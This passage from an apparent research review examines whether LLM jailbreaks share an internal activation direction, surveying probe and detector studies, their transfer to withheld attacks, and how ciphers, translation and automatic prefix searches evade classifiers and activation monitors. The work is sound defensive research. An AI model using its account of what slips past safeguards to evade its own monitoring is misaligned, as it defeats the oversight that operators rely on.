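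Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and withheld each in turn from the probes' training data. Average accuracy on the withheld attack was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model, which they say had no safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Steering the models with the probes changed how often the models complied, so at least some of these features affect behaviour.

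The poor transfer is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks, because it has two other possible explanations. One is that the probes may have learned to recognize which attack each prompt came from. Success rates varied widely between attacks, from a median of 26% to over 90% in the Mistral model. If half the prompts came from an attack that works 90% of the time and half from one that works 10% of the time, a probe could reach 90% accuracy just by recognizing the attack, but this would not help it predict the success of a withheld attack.

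Accuracy also depends on the threshold. If a probe predicts success for every prompt from a new attack and only 35% succeed, its accuracy is 35%, even if it gave every success a higher score than every failure. Accuracy below chance therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

Their result is also compatible with Ball and colleagues' steering experiments. Subtracting one attack's vector can restore refusal for another attack even if the shared component doesn't predict which attempts will succeed. For example, each attack might need to push a different distance along the same direction, or failed attempts might contain much of the shared component too.

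David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report much better transfer on a different task, separating malicious from harmless prompts. They computed a malicious direction from some data sources and tested it on a withheld source. The AUROC was 0.93 for a Llama model and 0.96 for a Qwen model. For a Gemma model it was only 0.74, but it rose to 0.93 when they followed the prompt with a short instruction to classify it. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved detection about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

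This supports the idea that malicious inputs share a direction, but not necessarily that successful jailbreaks share the change that makes them work. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, and the labels didn't record whether the model complied. David and Fomin also avoid claiming that their probe detects harmfulness itself. *False Sense of Security* (2025) had earlier found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data were 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on unfamiliar data, and attributed the drop to the probes' reliance on superficial patterns.

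A detector can also have a high AUROC and give almost no protection. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of ordinary prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a detector limited to flagging 5% of ordinary prompts catches no attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar case on Llama 2. One detector caught 11.4% of the prompts from a suffix attack when it flagged 5.4% of ordinary prompts, and all of the attack prompts when it flagged 7.6% of ordinary ones.

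Researchers tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on twelve families of jailbreak. One was a linear probe trained on 800 malicious and 800 harmless prompts, with no examples from the twelve families. The table gives the probe's average detection rates, with thresholds set on prompts from real users.

| Model | AUROC | Caught, 5% false alarms allowed | Caught, 1% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
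| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

None of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues built on internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attack prompts on average at the stricter setting. That figure includes attack prompts that didn't work, so it doesn't measure how many harmful answers a detector would have prevented.

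The averages also hide large differences between attack families. A detector that compares each prompt with stored examples caught 0.2% of suffix-attack prompts on Llama 3. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts built like that attack, detection of the suffix attack rose to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the suffix attack from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

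If all the families occupied one region, we would expect examples of one family to help the detector recognize the others. The losses suggest that the families don't all occupy one region, but the losses may partly result from the detector's design. It measures how the malicious and harmless examples are ordered around a prompt, so changing the examples alters the score of every prompt.

A detector can transfer almost perfectly to unfamiliar attacks when they share a narrow goal with the attacks it was trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studied four families of attack that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and withheld each family in turn from training. Its detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average, with no false alarms. These attacks probably have much more in common than jailbreaks do, since jailbreaks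 can carry almost any harmful request.

### A test on later attacks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a text classifier on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own predictions almost eliminated this increase. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier detected 99.7% of jailbreaks over the test period with retraining and 95.8% without it.

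The slow decline suggests that the wording of handwritten jailbreaks changes gradually. But about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on one website. Piet and colleagues simulated daily use by drawing templates at random, with popular ones more likely to appear. A template from the first month could therefore reappear in the tenth, so later test prompts didn't always contain new attacks.

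The retrained classifier did much worse on AutoDAN and GCG, two automatic searches that were missing from the dataset. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful replies. Training the classifier on its own labels can't fix this, because it would label most of the new attacks as harmless.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests suspicious prompts on other requests. When a reply looks harmful, the monitor replaces the request in the prompt with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers them too. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. The method relies only on a jailbreak working for other requests, and assumes nothing about activations or wording. But the check can begin only after the model produces a harmful reply, and it can miss jailbreaks tailored to a single request.

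### The attacks missing from the samples

A convergence result applies only to attacks like the ones in the study. In the first version of their paper, Ball and colleagues left out two common text encodings, along with attacks that need several turns or control of the system prompt. Piet and colleagues' dataset likewise covers handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that work for many requests.

Recent attackers seem to rely heavily on the kinds of attack that these studies excluded. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, which encode the request and often the reply. Some jailbreaks combined several strategies, so predicting a new attack's text may partly involve predicting new combinations of familiar techniques.

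Stronger models make ciphers more useful to attackers, because they can decode schemes that weaker models can't. Across the 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. The loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured when text was disguised is therefore a less dependable protection than it seemed.

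The collection isn't a random sample of attacks in use, and many of its jailbreaks had to get past separate classifiers as well as the model's refusal training. Ciphers may be common in the collection because they hide text from classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also tested an automatic search for a prefix that evades the classifiers. The search succeeded 92% to 100% of the time with almost no loss of capability, so attackers don't always need a cipher.

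Ciphers could work differently from the jailbreaks in most activation studies. A model may learn from its general training to decode a cipher, while its safety training consists mostly of requests in ordinary language. The encoded request might then never activate the signal for harm, so the attack would have no refusal to suppress.

A jailbreak vector can't show whether an attack suppressed the refusal signal or never triggered it. Suppose a model refuses when this signal exceeds 1, and a plain harmful request raises it to 3. A suffix might let the signal reach 3 in an early layer and push it down to 0.5 later, while a cipher might keep it at 0.5 throughout. Subtracting the plain request's value at the end of the prompt gives −2.5 for both attacks, so they would appear to share a direction even though only the suffix suppressed the signal.

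Encoding harmless requests with the same cipher would give a better test. If d̂ is the harm direction, scaled to length 1, the remaining harm signal is

G = [h(encoded harmful request) − h(encoded harmless request)] · d̂

A value of G near zero in every layer and at every token of the request would suggest that the model never represented the request as harmful. If G is large at first and disappears later in the prompt, the attack probably suppressed the signal. The measurement should continue into the reply, because a model might represent the request as harmful only after decoding it.

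The existing activation evidence is consistent with obfuscation either suppressing a harm signal or preventing it from appearing. Chua and colleagues found that hiding a request in computer code lowered both the harm and the refusal signals, but they measured a late layer, where the two can look the same. Ball and colleagues included one attack that obfuscates the request. Subtracting its vector in MPT stopped all 280 test jailbreaks, so the vector contains something relevant to other attacks, but that would happen in either case.

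Translation into a little-used language resembles a cipher in this respect. Apart from the suffix attack, Tehabsim and colleagues found nine combinations of detector and model in which a large family of attacks had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. In eight of the nine, that family was translated requests. The high AUROC might mean that the model still represented some of the harm, or only that the detector was responding to an unusual language.

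### What a failed prediction would show

Surprising wording in a new attack is hardly evidence against convergence by itself. If a detector misses the attack, researchers would first need to confirm that the attack gets harmful answers, then check whether the detector scored the attack's successful attempts above its failed ones. If it did, the threshold was wrong and the shared direction may be intact. The shared direction would be in doubt if the new jailbreak vector were nearly at right angles to the known ones and subtracting the known vectors failed to restore refusal.

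If subtracting the known vectors restores refusal but the new endpoints are far from the old ones, the new and known attacks may still share a direction, but they don't share a region. They don't share a basin if the new search, allowed to continue after its first success, settles away from the known endpoints and returns to the same place after a disturbance.

Every successful jailbreak crosses from refusal to compliance by definition, so no new attack can refute the prediction that attacks share this crossing. But that prediction doesn't help a defender decide where to look before the model has complied.

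A detector may catch a new family of attacks because the prompts still contain recognizable harmful content, even if they jailbreak the model in an entirely new way, so even a correct prediction needs checking. Ciphers are a useful test because they hide that content. If known jailbreak vectors failed to predict how successful cipher attacks change the activations, convergence might still hold for attacks on requests that the model recognizes as harmful.
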